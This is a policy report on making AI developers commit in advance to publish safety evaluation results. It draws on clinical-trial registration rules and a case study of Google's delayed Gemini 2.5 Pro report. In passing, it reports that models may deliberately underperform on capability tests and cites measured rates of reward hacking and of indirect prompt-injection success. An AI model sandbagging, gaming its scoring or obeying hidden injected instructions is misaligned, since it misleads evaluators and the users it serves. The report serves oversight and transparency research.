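# Committing in Advance to Publish AI Safety Evaluations: What Developers Should Report and When

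## What safety evaluations are, and why a promise to publish them matters

A safety evaluation tests what harm an AI model could do or help with, how the model tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. The companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, run these tests before release, after release and while their own staff use the model. They mostly decide for themselves which results to publish and when. A reporting commitment limits that freedom because the company promises publicly, before anyone knows the results, which ones it will publish and by when.

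Training shapes a model's abilities without anyone designing them one by one. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Declare and Justify* that developers can learn what a system can do only by testing it, and that even testing sometimes fails to reveal this. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), the results help developers decide whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards to ship with it, and what to work on in the next round of safety training.

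### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

A capability test measures what a model can do when evaluators try hard to get it to succeed. As Barnett and Thiergart describe the process, evaluators work out how a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones, and try to get the model to complete them. Success triggers some action, such as holding back the release. One proxy for hacking skill is the capture-the-flag challenge, which the British government's AI Security Institute describes in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The evaluator hides a "flag" in a target computer system, gives the model a set of tools, and checks automatically whether it finds the flag. A failure is harder to interpret than a success, because the model may lack the skill, the evaluators may have prompted it badly, or it may have underperformed on purpose, a possibility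 that Barnett and Thiergart take seriously. Readers therefore can't learn much from a low score unless they know how hard the evaluators tried.

A behaviour test measures what a model tends to do. The startup Gray Swan ran models through 25 scenarios to see how often they would exploit a gap in the scoring to get a high mark without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch story. Anthropic uses the term "safety eval" only for tests like this, which measure propensity rather than ability. A wider meaning that includes tests of ability suits the question of publication better, since developers can publish or withhold any kind of result.

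A safeguard test measures whether a model's protections withstand an attack. Gray Swan tested indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page. Across 15 attacks, the probability of success was 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 2.3% against Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Because many safeguards are added on top of a model, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers in *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* to test the whole system as well as the model alone. One product can therefore have two valid results for the same danger, a pre-mitigation result without safeguards and a post-mitigation result with them.

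### When developers test, and who sees the results

Testing can start during training. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, companies once relied on a final check before launch but are now investing in evaluation throughout development, so that they can find weaknesses while there is time to change the safeguards. The next stage is internal deployment, when the company that built a model uses it internally. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that this stage lasts weeks or months. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

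Time for testing is tightest just before release. The AI Security Institute sorts its tests into tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. Closer manual probing takes one to two weeks, and full red-teaming, in which experts try to draw out dangerous abilities or break the safeguards, can take several weeks. After release, the institute would test again when a developer updates a model or connects it to new tools such as web search, and when outsiders discover a new way around the safeguards. A result can therefore go out of date even if the model stays the same. Ongoing evaluation means all testing that continues or repeats outside a launch, whether during training, in internal use or after release.

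The public sees only part of this. The public's main source is the system card (or model card), which *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) defines as a document covering a developer's safety testing for newly deployed models. Some developers add to their cards later; OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists several addenda, one of them dated 29 October 2026. A few also publish broader reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, assesses the risk from the company's models together and includes notes on unreleased ones.

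Outside testers see more than the public but cannot always publish what they learn. When METR (2026), an independent testing organisation, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its post. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI lets evaluators publish freely on tests that they run independently on a released model, but it requires prior approval for work from the pre-release period and has the final say on what goes into its system cards. OpenAI told the Institute that it reports outside findings "where possible and relevant". Governments also depend on what developers choose to share. Under one of the company policies graded in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the developer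 aims to inform governments about models with critical capabilities but chooses what to tell them, and it does not commit to publishing its evaluation reports.

### The seven elements of a reporting commitment

A promise to "be transparent about safety" commits a developer to almost nothing specific. A usable commitment has seven elements, all of which a water company would also need in a promise to publish its tests.

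| Element | What it settles | The water company's version |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | It names the models and the tests that the promise covers. | We test for lead and bacteria at every school in town. |
| Trigger | It names the event that starts the duty to report, such as a release, a calendar date, internal use or an incident. | The duty starts on the first of each month and after any burst main. |
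| Deadline | It fixes how long the developer has after the trigger. | We publish within ten days. |
| Content | It lists what the published document must contain. | We give the figure for each tap beside the legal limit, and not just the word "safe". |
| Withholding rule | It states what the developer may leave out, and on what grounds. | We may omit the location of a pumping station, and we mark the gap. |
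| Outside check | It names who, other than the developer, verifies the report. | A laboratory that we do not own retests one sample in twenty. |
| Consequence | It states what follows if the report is late or incomplete. | Every household gets money off its next bill. |

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) ask whether developers should report a set number of days before or after deployment, or when a model crosses a threshold of capability or risk. They leave the question open but note that a threshold may be harder to define. A threshold also makes a public promise harder to check, because outsiders cannot see when a model crosses it and so cannot tell when the developer's time to publish began.

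Developers can have legitimate reasons to withhold parts of an evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum warns that openness in high-risk fields can spread dangerous information, and that published test questions may enter the training data of later models and make the test unreliable. It suggests publishing some questions and withholding the rest. OpenAI set a more precise rule in a pilot announced in November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, under which four outside organisations place assessors inside the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. This last permission matters most because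 readers who know what kind of evidence is missing can take that into account.

The same pilot shows the problem with loose wording. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". When the programme arrived, a safety researcher quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the organisations seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Because the promise never defined the access, both sides can hold their position.

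Kolt and colleagues suggest using something like a bond to penalise developers that break their promise. Developers would deposit money before joining a reporting scheme and get it back in instalments for as long as they took part in good faith.

### Why promise before the results are in

Selective reporting means publishing only the results that look good, which a developer can do without lying. A developer that has already seen its results can choose which tests, model versions and scoring methods to report. Experiments in *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) showed that the scoring method alone could create or reverse an apparent safety finding. Business Standard gives the example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. The model does well on a test of refusals, though a person in distress may need an empathetic reply and directions to human help. Developers have also differed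 over whether to report results from before or after safeguards are applied. According to *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Anthropic published only pre-mitigation results for its Claude 3 and 3.5 models, while Google's model card for Gemini 1.5 gave only post-mitigation results, so readers could not compare them.

A commitment that specifies in detail what a developer will publish removes most of these choices before they become tempting. It is similar to pre-registration, which means recording a test plan before the test, but less strict. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends pre-registration to guard against reframing after the fact, and *Safety Under Scaffolding* describes it as "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. Developers could still leave a test out of their reports entirely. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting template, therefore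 includes a question about whether evaluators ran a test on earlier versions of the model and did not report it.

The AI Security Institute calls rigorous testing on tight timelines a key challenge, particularly before deployment, and its work on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is an example. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its own red-teaming had confirmed the final safeguards against serious hacking requests. The institute could not properly test that final configuration, so readers had to rely on the company's word. California has since sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleges that the company's culture puts growth and speed above safety. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, which describes the suit, does not report a court ruling on that allegation.

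When a company has publicly committed to a publication date months in advance, a manager who wants to postpone a report has to break a public promise rather than just reschedule. Many promises don't include a date. Kolt and colleagues quote a 2023 pledge to the US government about reporting capabilities and limitations, and the quoted words contain no date.

Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that a legal duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. A voluntary promise could have the same effect, because a developer that must publish whatever it finds has a reason to look less hard. To avoid this, the promise has to name the tests that the developer will run. If it covers only "the results of our testing", the developer can disclose less by testing less.

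### What silence tells an outsider

When a developer hasn't promised to publish, a missing report means very little, because developers with good results often stay silent too. A commitment changes that. Nobody has measured the actual rates, but suppose for illustration that 10% of models have a worrying result. Without a commitment, developers publish 60% of good results and 20% of worrying ones. With one, they publish 95% of good results and 50% of worrying ones on time. The chance that a missing report hides a worrying result is then about 18% without a commitment and 53% with one.

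| Out of 1,000 models | Without a commitment | With a commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Good results not published (of 900) | 360 | 45 |
| Worrying results not published (of 100) | 80 | 50 |
| Silent models in all | 440 | 95 |
| Chance that a silent model has a worrying result | 80/440, about 18% | 50/95, about 53% |

An outsider who hears nothing should raise their estimate from 10% to about 18% in the first case and to about 53% in the second. Even in the second case, close to half of the silent developers are only late with a report, so silence is a reason to ask but doesn't prove that a developer is hiding something worse. Asking becomes practical in the second case because there are 95 silent developers to contact instead of 440.

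When a developer stays silent, the odds that its result was worrying are the starting odds multiplied by a ratio, which is the share of worrying results that developers hold back divided by the share of good results that they hold back. The starting odds are 1 to 9. Without the commitment, the ratio is 80% over 40%, or 2, so the odds become 2 to 9. With it, the ratio is 50% over 5%, or 10, so the odds become 10 to 9.

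The example therefore depends heavily on developers with good results publishing on time. If only 80% of good results came out on time, the ratio would fall to 2.5 and silence would raise the chance of a worrying result to about 22%, barely more than with no commitment. The starting rate also matters. If 1% of models had a worrying result, silence under the commitment would raise the chance of one to about 9%. The calculation also assumes that a commitment does not change how hard developers test, and that developers who sign up have the same mix of results as those who do not. Finally, outsiders can learn from silence only if they know a report is due, and they would not notice a missing report on a model that exists only inside the company.

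### Who uses the results

Kolt and colleagues sort information by who needs it. Details of training runs, such as architecture and computing power, would go only to governments. Evaluation results, incidents and safeguards would go to governments, other developers and independent experts. The scheme covers only trusted recipients, who do not include customers or the general public. Charnock (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, also distinguishes public documents, such as system cards, from private periodic reports to regulators. A public commitment can therefore leave the most sensitive material for private reports.

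Governments use evaluation results to decide what to investigate next. Under the scheme Kolt and colleagues propose, officials who learn of a new hacking or biological capability may consult national security experts, question the developer, order or run further tests, or recommend a change in regulatory standards. A warning can also prompt defensive work. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) gives the example of Anthropic's research on software vulnerabilities found by AI, which could lead operators of critical infrastructure to adopt AI for defence.

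If one developer finds a danger in its model and reports it, others can check their own models for it and revise their safeguards. Kolt and colleagues propose sharing such findings only with companies that contribute their own. Open publication removes that incentive to contribute, since a company that reports nothing can still read everyone else's reports.

Researchers need the method as well as the score to decide whether to believe a result. Full evaluation reports and transcripts would let them spot a faulty method or a misleading result, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), though transcripts can contain hazardous information and may need redaction.

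Customers have the most obvious use for published evaluations. Before signing a contract, a firm deciding whether to let an AI agent read its incoming email would want to know whether hidden instructions take over the model 2% of the time or 94% of the time.

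## Lessons from medicine: registering tests before running them

Medicine had trouble with selective reporting long before AI did. A company that runs several trials of a drug and publishes only the successful ones makes the drug look better than it is, and doctors prescribe it on that evidence. The United States now requires the sponsors of many trials to register them publicly and report the results by a fixed date. Researchers have measured how often sponsors meet that deadline, which gives some idea of what a reporting deadline achieves when the authorities rarely enforce it.

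### How trial registration works

Ideally, before a trial starts, its sponsor (the organisation that initiates and controls it) records on a public website who will take part, what treatment they will get and which outcomes the trial will measure. The primary outcome is the main measure of whether the treatment worked. Suppose a company registers a heart drug trial with deaths within one year as the primary outcome. If the drug prevents no deaths but lowers blood pressure, the company can still publish the blood pressure result. But readers can look up the entry and see that the company set out to show something else.

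In the US, the duty to report comes from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Amendments Act of 2007. Results are due on the website ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the "primary completion date", when the last participant has the final check-up for the primary outcome, according to *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, Lancet, 2020). People disagreed about which trials the Act covered until a regulation known as the Final Rule settled this in 2017. The rule lets sponsors request a delay, for instance when a product is not yet on the market, and lets the FDA fine them more than $10,000 a day for each overdue trial.

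The deadline for registering a clinical trial is 21 days after the first participant enrols, according to a compliance guide from IntuitionLabs. Three weeks matter little in a trial that runs for years, but an automated AI test can finish in an afternoon, so a developer given the same deadline could register its plan after seeing the score. Many trials also start unregistered. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* reports that 64% of 1,091 trials at seven Californian universities were registered in advance.

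### How many sponsors report on time

Results from the first trials under the Final Rule came due in January 2018. DeVito and colleagues downloaded the whole registry repeatedly until September 2019 and checked all 316,342 entries against the rule's criteria. They excluded trials the rule did not cover, trials whose results were not yet due and 666 with permission to delay, which left 4,209. Sponsors had reported results on time for 1,722 of these (40.9%), and on time or late for 2,686 (63.8%). The count favours the sponsors, because the researchers left out doubtful cases and counted results still under the registry's quality review as reported.

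The deadline had some effect. Reporting rose steeply as the due date approached, especially among companies, though the median report arrived after 424 days, 59 days late. The odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for companies as for sponsors outside industry and the US government, but once a company's trial was overdue, it was more likely than other trials to stay unreported. The US government reported the smallest share of its trials on time, 31.4%.

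DeVito and colleagues estimate that the FDA could have collected over $4 billion in fines by 2019. They found no fines and no public record of any other enforcement under the Final Rule. An FDA official told them that the agency preferred voluntary compliance. They blame the lack of enforcement for the poor compliance, which is plausible, but they had no comparison group of sponsors facing real fines.

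On 30 March 2026 the FDA messaged more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that seemed to lack results, again seeking voluntary compliance (FDA, 2026). Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026) reports that, by the FDA's count, nearly 30% of the trials "highly likely" to fall under the rule had no public results. King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026) puts the figure at 29.6% and adds that the FDA did not disclose the period it examined. This is lower than the 36% without results in 2019, but the two counts use different criteria. Citeline's *The FDA and Trial Results* points out that some of the messages also seem to have gone to sponsors with valid permission to delay.

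Enforcement has grown a little. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* counts 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and 8 formal ones since 2021. After campaigners petitioned it, the FDA agreed to publish its preliminary notices but refused to impose penalties, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

An outsider can infer little from a missing report, because most sponsors in the 2019 count missed the deadline. But the registry let three university researchers find every overdue trial and list them on a public website. Nobody could calculate a similar reporting rate for AI safety evaluations, because nobody has a list of the tests that developers planned.

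### What picking the best result does to a safety score

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 10% of a certain kind of request, and its developer measures this rate with 100 prompts. The measured rate will differ from 10% by chance, typically by about 3 percentage points (the standard error is √(0.10 × 0.90 / 100) = 0.03), so one run might give 8% and the next 13%.

Suppose the developer has five versions of the model, all equally unsafe, and publishes only the lowest failure rate. The lowest of five draws from a normal distribution falls on average 1.16 standard errors below the true value, so the published rate will average 10 − 1.16 × 3, or about 6.5%. (An exact calculation with whole numbers of failures gives 6.6%.) The published rate is about a third too low, even though the developer has falsified nothing.

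A pass mark makes this more serious. If company policy allows release at five failures or fewer, a single version has about a 6% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of five versions passes is about 26%.

| Equivalent versions tested | Average of the lowest score, 100 prompts | Average of the lowest score, 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 4.4% | 8.2% |

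Longer tests reduce the error, but readers still need to know how many versions the developer tried. The table assumes that the scores vary independently, but if every version gets the same prompts and fails on the same ones, the scores move together and the gap narrows. Publishing all five scores would have been more useful, because their average has a standard error of only 1.3 points.

### PREP-Eval, step by step

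To prevent this, a developer can fix the version, the prompts and the scoring before the test. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, a protocol from 2026, set out how to do so for AI evaluations in six phases:

1. The evaluators state why they are testing and exactly which system, and they define success in numbers, including how much uncertainty they will accept. They also list their resources and what could go wrong.
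2. They compare the available methods, choose one and justify the choice by more than its popularity. They also decide how they will analyse the data.
3. They write a project plan with a timeline and submit everything so far to a repository that stamps it with the time. This is the pre-registration.
4. They try the test on a small scale, fix any faults, and then collect the full data.
5. They look over the data, run the planned analysis, and check its assumptions and any odd results.
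6. They draw conclusions, review how the process went, and file a final report alongside the original plan.

Evaluators may change the plan as they work. A pilot may reveal that the instructions are confusing, or the first data may reveal the need for a different rule on which answers to exclude. Evaluators record each change and the reason for it, and the final report has to explain every departure from the registered plan. A team that works in short cycles can keep the plan in a version-control system, which preserves each edit.

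Carro and colleagues apply the protocol to an earlier project that searched for prompts that would make GPT-3, an old OpenAI model, produce false statements. Their reconstructed plan sets a target of more than 70% false statements, and the project reached 74%. With about 100 prompts, the standard error is roughly 4.4 points, so 74% is less than one standard error above the target. The original team had not publicly registered a plan, and Carro and colleagues wrote theirs after the results were out, so readers cannot tell from it whether anyone had chosen 70% in advance.

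The PREP-Eval protocol lets evaluators keep the registration private or share it only with a review board, and they may remove sensitive details. It also lets them decide whether to publish the final report, and by when. A developer could follow every step and publish nothing, so a reporting commitment would have to add a duty to publish by a set date.

### Cheap reruns and unreported runs

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, studies experiments that use AI models in place of human participants. Recruiting people is slow and expensive, which limits how many variations a researcher can try. With an AI model, the researcher can change the wording of the prompt, the model, the settings or the treatment of refusals, and run each variation in seconds for pennies. Researchers leave most of these attempts out of the published paper.

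Vaccaro ran 2,430 variations of a test for anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull later estimates towards it. Some variations showed strong anchoring, some showed none, and in some the estimates moved away from the number. A researcher could therefore pick three models that agreed and present them as confirmation of one another.

Some economists doubt that pre-registration is worth much when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap reruns make it more necessary. In her template, researchers give the exact model version and the full text of the prompts, and disclose how many prompts and models they tried while preparing the study. She also argues that sharing the code is not enough, because it lets others repeat the final run but doesn't show them the discarded ones.

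Her argument applies to some safety tests more than others. She notes that standard benchmarks leave less room for this kind of search because their questions and scoring are fixed. A custom test of whether an AI agent will deceive its user leaves much more room, since the developer writes both the scenario and the scoring rule.

The reporting framework behind *Evaluation Cards* covers pre-registration and pilot runs. But the online tool built on it leaves both to separate registration systems, because its designers feared that evaluators would not fill in fields about unpublished work. The tool gathers only public results, so unpublished runs do not appear in it. Other people's results rarely fill the gap. The tool's data cover 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure,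 their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold about half the time.

### Proving that a secret plan has not changed

Some test plans, such as those for biological weapons, are too dangerous to publish. A developer can keep such a plan secret and still prove later that the plan did not change, by publishing a cryptographic hash of it in advance. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the file, or to make two files with the same string.

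Before hashing the plan, the developer adds a long random number to it. Otherwise, an outsider who guessed everything except the pass mark could hash the plan with each possible pass mark until one matched. The developer then publishes the hash where the developer cannot later alter it, such as in a public log run by someone else, because the hash does not show when it was made. After the test, the developer releases the plan and the random number so that anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. If the plan must stay secret, an outside auditor can do this in private. The developer can also hash each part separately, to reveal the pass mark and the number of runs but not the dangerous prompts.

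A match proves that the plan existed when the hash appeared and has not changed since. It cannot show that the developer wrote the plan before seeing the results, followed it, or reported the results honestly. Vaccaro's template has researchers confirm that they have not begun collecting data, but she concedes that this "does not guarantee compliance".

A developer could also publish hashes of 20 different plans and reveal only the one that turned out well. To prevent this, it would have to number its tests publicly, commit to one plan per test, and promise to reveal every hashed plan by a set date.

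### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

The American trial rule and PREP-Eval complement each other when set against the seven elements of a reporting commitment.

| Element | US rule for clinical trials | PREP-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Certain trials of drugs, devices and other treatments | Any evaluation whose main subject is an AI system |
| Trigger | The last check-up for the primary outcome | The end of planning, then the end of the evaluation |
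| Deadline | One year | None |
| Content | Results in a standard table | The plan, the findings and every deviation |
| Withholding rule | Sponsors can get permission to delay | Evaluators may remove sensitive details or register privately |
| Outside check | The registry reviews quality, and anyone can look for overdue trials | Optional feedback from outsiders |
| Consequence | Daily fines, with none found by 2019 | None |

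Clinical trials have a regulator and a central registry. The American law also holds sponsors to what they enter in the registry, so a sponsor that fails to correct a wrong completion date can be in breach as a result. Carro and colleagues leave open who would receive registrations for AI evaluations and how to handle dangerous information in them. An AI developer can publish a list of its planned tests without waiting for a regulator.

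The one-year deadline would be far too long for AI. A drug's formula stays the same while the sponsor writes up the trial, but a developer may update a model several times in a year or replace it. Results that arrive a year later may describe a product nobody uses any more. Developers might also give speed as a reason not to register at all, and Carro and colleagues accept that their protocol is poorly suited to very short timelines. Yet they also cite the AI Security Institute, which says it uses pre-registration to speed up its work.

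Exploratory testing is harder to register in advance. Experts who probe a model for weaknesses follow whatever looks promising, and a plan that listed every prompt would prevent that. Vaccaro would let researchers explore freely as long as they label the findings as exploratory. She also allows branching plans, in which researchers specify in advance what they will do if a first stage gives a certain result. A developer could register the number of testers, their hours and the model version, and then report what they found, so that readers would at least know how much effort went into the search.

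The forum post *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* considers a voluntary registry for researchers and concludes that it is probably not worthwhile, because many researchers would have to join and writing up failed experiments takes time. A single company can commit to reporting its own tests without the rest of the field joining. However, the post's concern about dangerous research does apply to companies. If a developer registers a test and then publishes nothing, outsiders may infer that it found something, even if it registered only a hash to hide the test's subject.

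In medicine, sponsors with many registered trials were far more likely to report results on time than those with few. Leading AI developers also test constantly and have staff for the work, so they might do better than the average trial sponsor. But a drug company needs the FDA to approve its next product, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with the agency even when the agency doesn't fine companies for reporting late.

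Routine tests are the easiest place to begin. Carro and colleagues think their full protocol is unnecessary where the methods are already standard, but a developer could still register one standing plan for such tests and use it for every new model. The plan could, for example, call for running 1,000 fixed prompts on the exact version the developer intends to release.

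## Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro: a promise without a date

American drug sponsors have a deadline for reporting their results, so outsiders can count those who miss it. Google and other AI companies promised in 2023, and again in 2024, to report on the safety of their models, but they set no deadline. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's test results weeks later. Critics accused the company of breaking its promises, Google denied it, and the wording of the promises gives some support to both sides.

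### The two pledges

In July 2023 Google and several other companies agreed to voluntary commitments, which the Biden White House published as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The scope is generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", a frontier that included models such as OpenAI's GPT-4. Each report should cover the model's important limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, the results of adversarial testing (red-teaming), and the safety evaluations the company ran, including those for dangerous capabilities where it is responsible to disclose them.

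Google and 15 other organisations made further promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, commits them to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". It also commits them to be open about how they assess and manage risks, and to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments take part in the assessment.

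| Element | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Generative models more powerful than the current frontier | Models that match or exceed the most advanced ones |
| Trigger | A "significant" public release | None for the reports |
| Deadline | None | None |
| Content | Safety evaluations, limitations, societal risks and adversarial test results | Capabilities, limitations, suitable and unsuitable uses, and how the company handles risk |
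| Withholding rule | Companies may leave out dangerous-capability results that it would be irresponsible to publish | Companies may leave out what would raise risk or expose commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit |
| Outside check | None on the report | None, but companies must explain any role that outsiders have |
| Consequence | None | None |

The Seoul signatories promised to publish a safety framework, the policy on which risks a company tests for and what it does about them, by the next summit in France. They could have set a similar deadline for publishing test results.

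### From release to full report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public for free on 25 March 2025 and labelled it "experimental". The date comes from *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, by the campaign group PauseAI. Google advertised the model as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", which made it hard to argue that the White House pledge didn't cover it. The announcement did not mention safety, according to Transformer.

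On 2 April a Google spokesperson told Fortune magazine that the company had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later, Nolan and Kahn (2025) noted in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that there was still no report. Google published the model card on 16 April. It was six pages long by Fortune's count and eight by TIME's, and had only a brief section on safety tests.

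Google added a 17-page document on 28 April. This one detailed specific evaluations and concluded that the model had made "significant" but not yet dangerous progress in areas including hacking. It mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. A longer report followed in late June, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025).

| Date in 2025 | Event | Days since release |
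|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Google opens the model to the public without any safety results | 0 |
| 2 April | Google tells Fortune that a report is "forthcoming" | 8 |
| 16 April | Google publishes a short model card | 22 |
| 28 April | Google adds evaluation details and mentions unnamed outside testers | 34 |
| Late June | Google publishes a longer report | About 90 |
| 29 August | PauseAI publishes a letter of protest from 60 British parliamentarians | 157 |

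In response to the letter, a Google spokesperson told TIME that the UK AI Security Institute and the private testers Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis had received the model. But Google gave the institute the model only after releasing it publicly, so the institute's findings could have led Google to fix or withdraw the model but could not have influenced the decision to launch it.

Google was less clear on this point in its official statement. It described "rigorous safety checks", including checks by the institute, as part of its "development process" and added that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Most readers would take that to mean the institute had tested the model before the public could use it.

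### Did Google break its promises?

The critics' best argument is the White House document's stated reason for the reports, that "users should understand the known capabilities and limitations" of the systems they use. People used Gemini 2.5 Pro for 22 days without even a short model card. The document's opening summary also refers to a duty to make sure products are safe "before introducing them to the public", which includes publishing the test results.

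*Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reported in April that Google had called the accusation "inaccurate". In August, Google told TIME that it was fulfilling its commitments. Google has a case if the pledges are read literally, because neither requires a company to publish at release, and a report published on day 22, or even day 90, is still a report on a public release.

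This defence would also excuse a report two years late. If any delay is acceptable, no outsider can show that a company has broken the pledge, because the company can always say the report is coming. A company that promises to report on its releases also knows that people will expect the report around the time they can start using the model. Google fell short of what an ordinary reader would have understood it to promise, even though the pledge set no deadline.

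PauseAI thinks its case about outside testers is stronger. It accuses Google of violating only the spirit of the Seoul promise to assess risks before deployment, but of explicitly violating the promise to explain governments' role. Fortune asked Google in April whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model, and Google did not answer. According to PauseAI, Google also left the question unanswered in every report it published up to June.

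Google could reply that in the Seoul clause it promised a general account of its process, not a list of testers for every model. The clause also sets no date. But Google promised to explain the role of governments, so it can hardly justify refusing to answer a reporter's question about that role. The AI Security Institute's late access is harder to call a breach, because the signatories promised to consider outside results only "as appropriate".

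Because of the delay, outsiders also could not tell whether Google was late in running its tests or only in writing them up. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, thought the thin card suggested that Google "hadn’t finished its safety testing" when it released the model. He also considered the more innocent explanation that Google had finished testing but now withheld results until a model reached all users. Google said that it had tested the model before release, but the card contained too little information for anyone to check this.

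If Google had promised to publish its evaluation results within 30 days of opening a model to the public, the deadline would have been 24 April. The short card came out eight days before that date, and the evaluation details came out four days after it. With that deadline, people would not have spent five months arguing over whether the report was late. They could still have argued over whether the short card contained enough to count, so a deadline also needs a list of required contents.

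One argument for setting the report's deadline some weeks after release is that safety staff already have little time before a launch, and a report due the same day might lead them to rush the tests or the writing. The developer would still have to finish its tests before release, and it could show that it had by publishing the date of each one.

### "Experimental" and "preview"

On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model had no safety report because it was an "experimental" release. According to TIME, she said that Google releases such a model in a limited way, collects feedback and improves it, then publishes a model card at the production launch.

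This would be reasonable for a trial with a few thousand volunteers, because the model may change before the final version and a detailed report could soon be out of date. But a few days before Doshi spoke, Google had given the model to all of its free users, hundreds of millions of people. The White House pledge has no exception for experiments, though it also doesn't define a public release.

By the time the card came out on 16 April, Google was calling the model a "preview", though PauseAI describes it as essentially the same model under a new name. The card was 22 days late counting from the "experimental" release, but on time counting from the "preview". Google also said that a more detailed technical report would come with the final version, so it could count that report as on time too. A company can therefore decide when its duty to report begins by choosing how to label a release.

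A model that keeps the "experimental" label may never get a report. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro and explains in a footnote that Google released it "as an experimental model only".

Google also changed what triggers publication when it told Fortune that it would publish a full safety report "once per model family". Bankston worried that Google would stop publishing separate results for versions trained further for a special purpose, such as coding or cybersecurity. He pointed out that these versions can behave very differently from the original model.

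According to Nolan, the parliamentarians asked Google to close these gaps by defining deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible and publishing evaluation reports on a set timeline for every future release. They also wanted it to name the government bodies and other outsiders who had tested each model, and give the exact dates of the testing. Of the seven elements, they asked for a trigger, a deadline and more information about outside checks, but not a penalty. Google replied that it stood by its testing and reporting and was fulfilling its commitments, but it did not announce a timeline. In late September, *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) still reported worries among civil society groups about Google DeepMind's "novel way to release new models".

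### Other late and missing reports of 2025

OpenAI also published late. It released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, in February 2025, and TIME found that the safety report followed 22 days later, the same delay as for Google's first card. OpenAI said it had tested the tool rigorously. Before the report came out, it gave some information about the tests to a journalist at Transformer who asked, but ordinary users had no access to that information.

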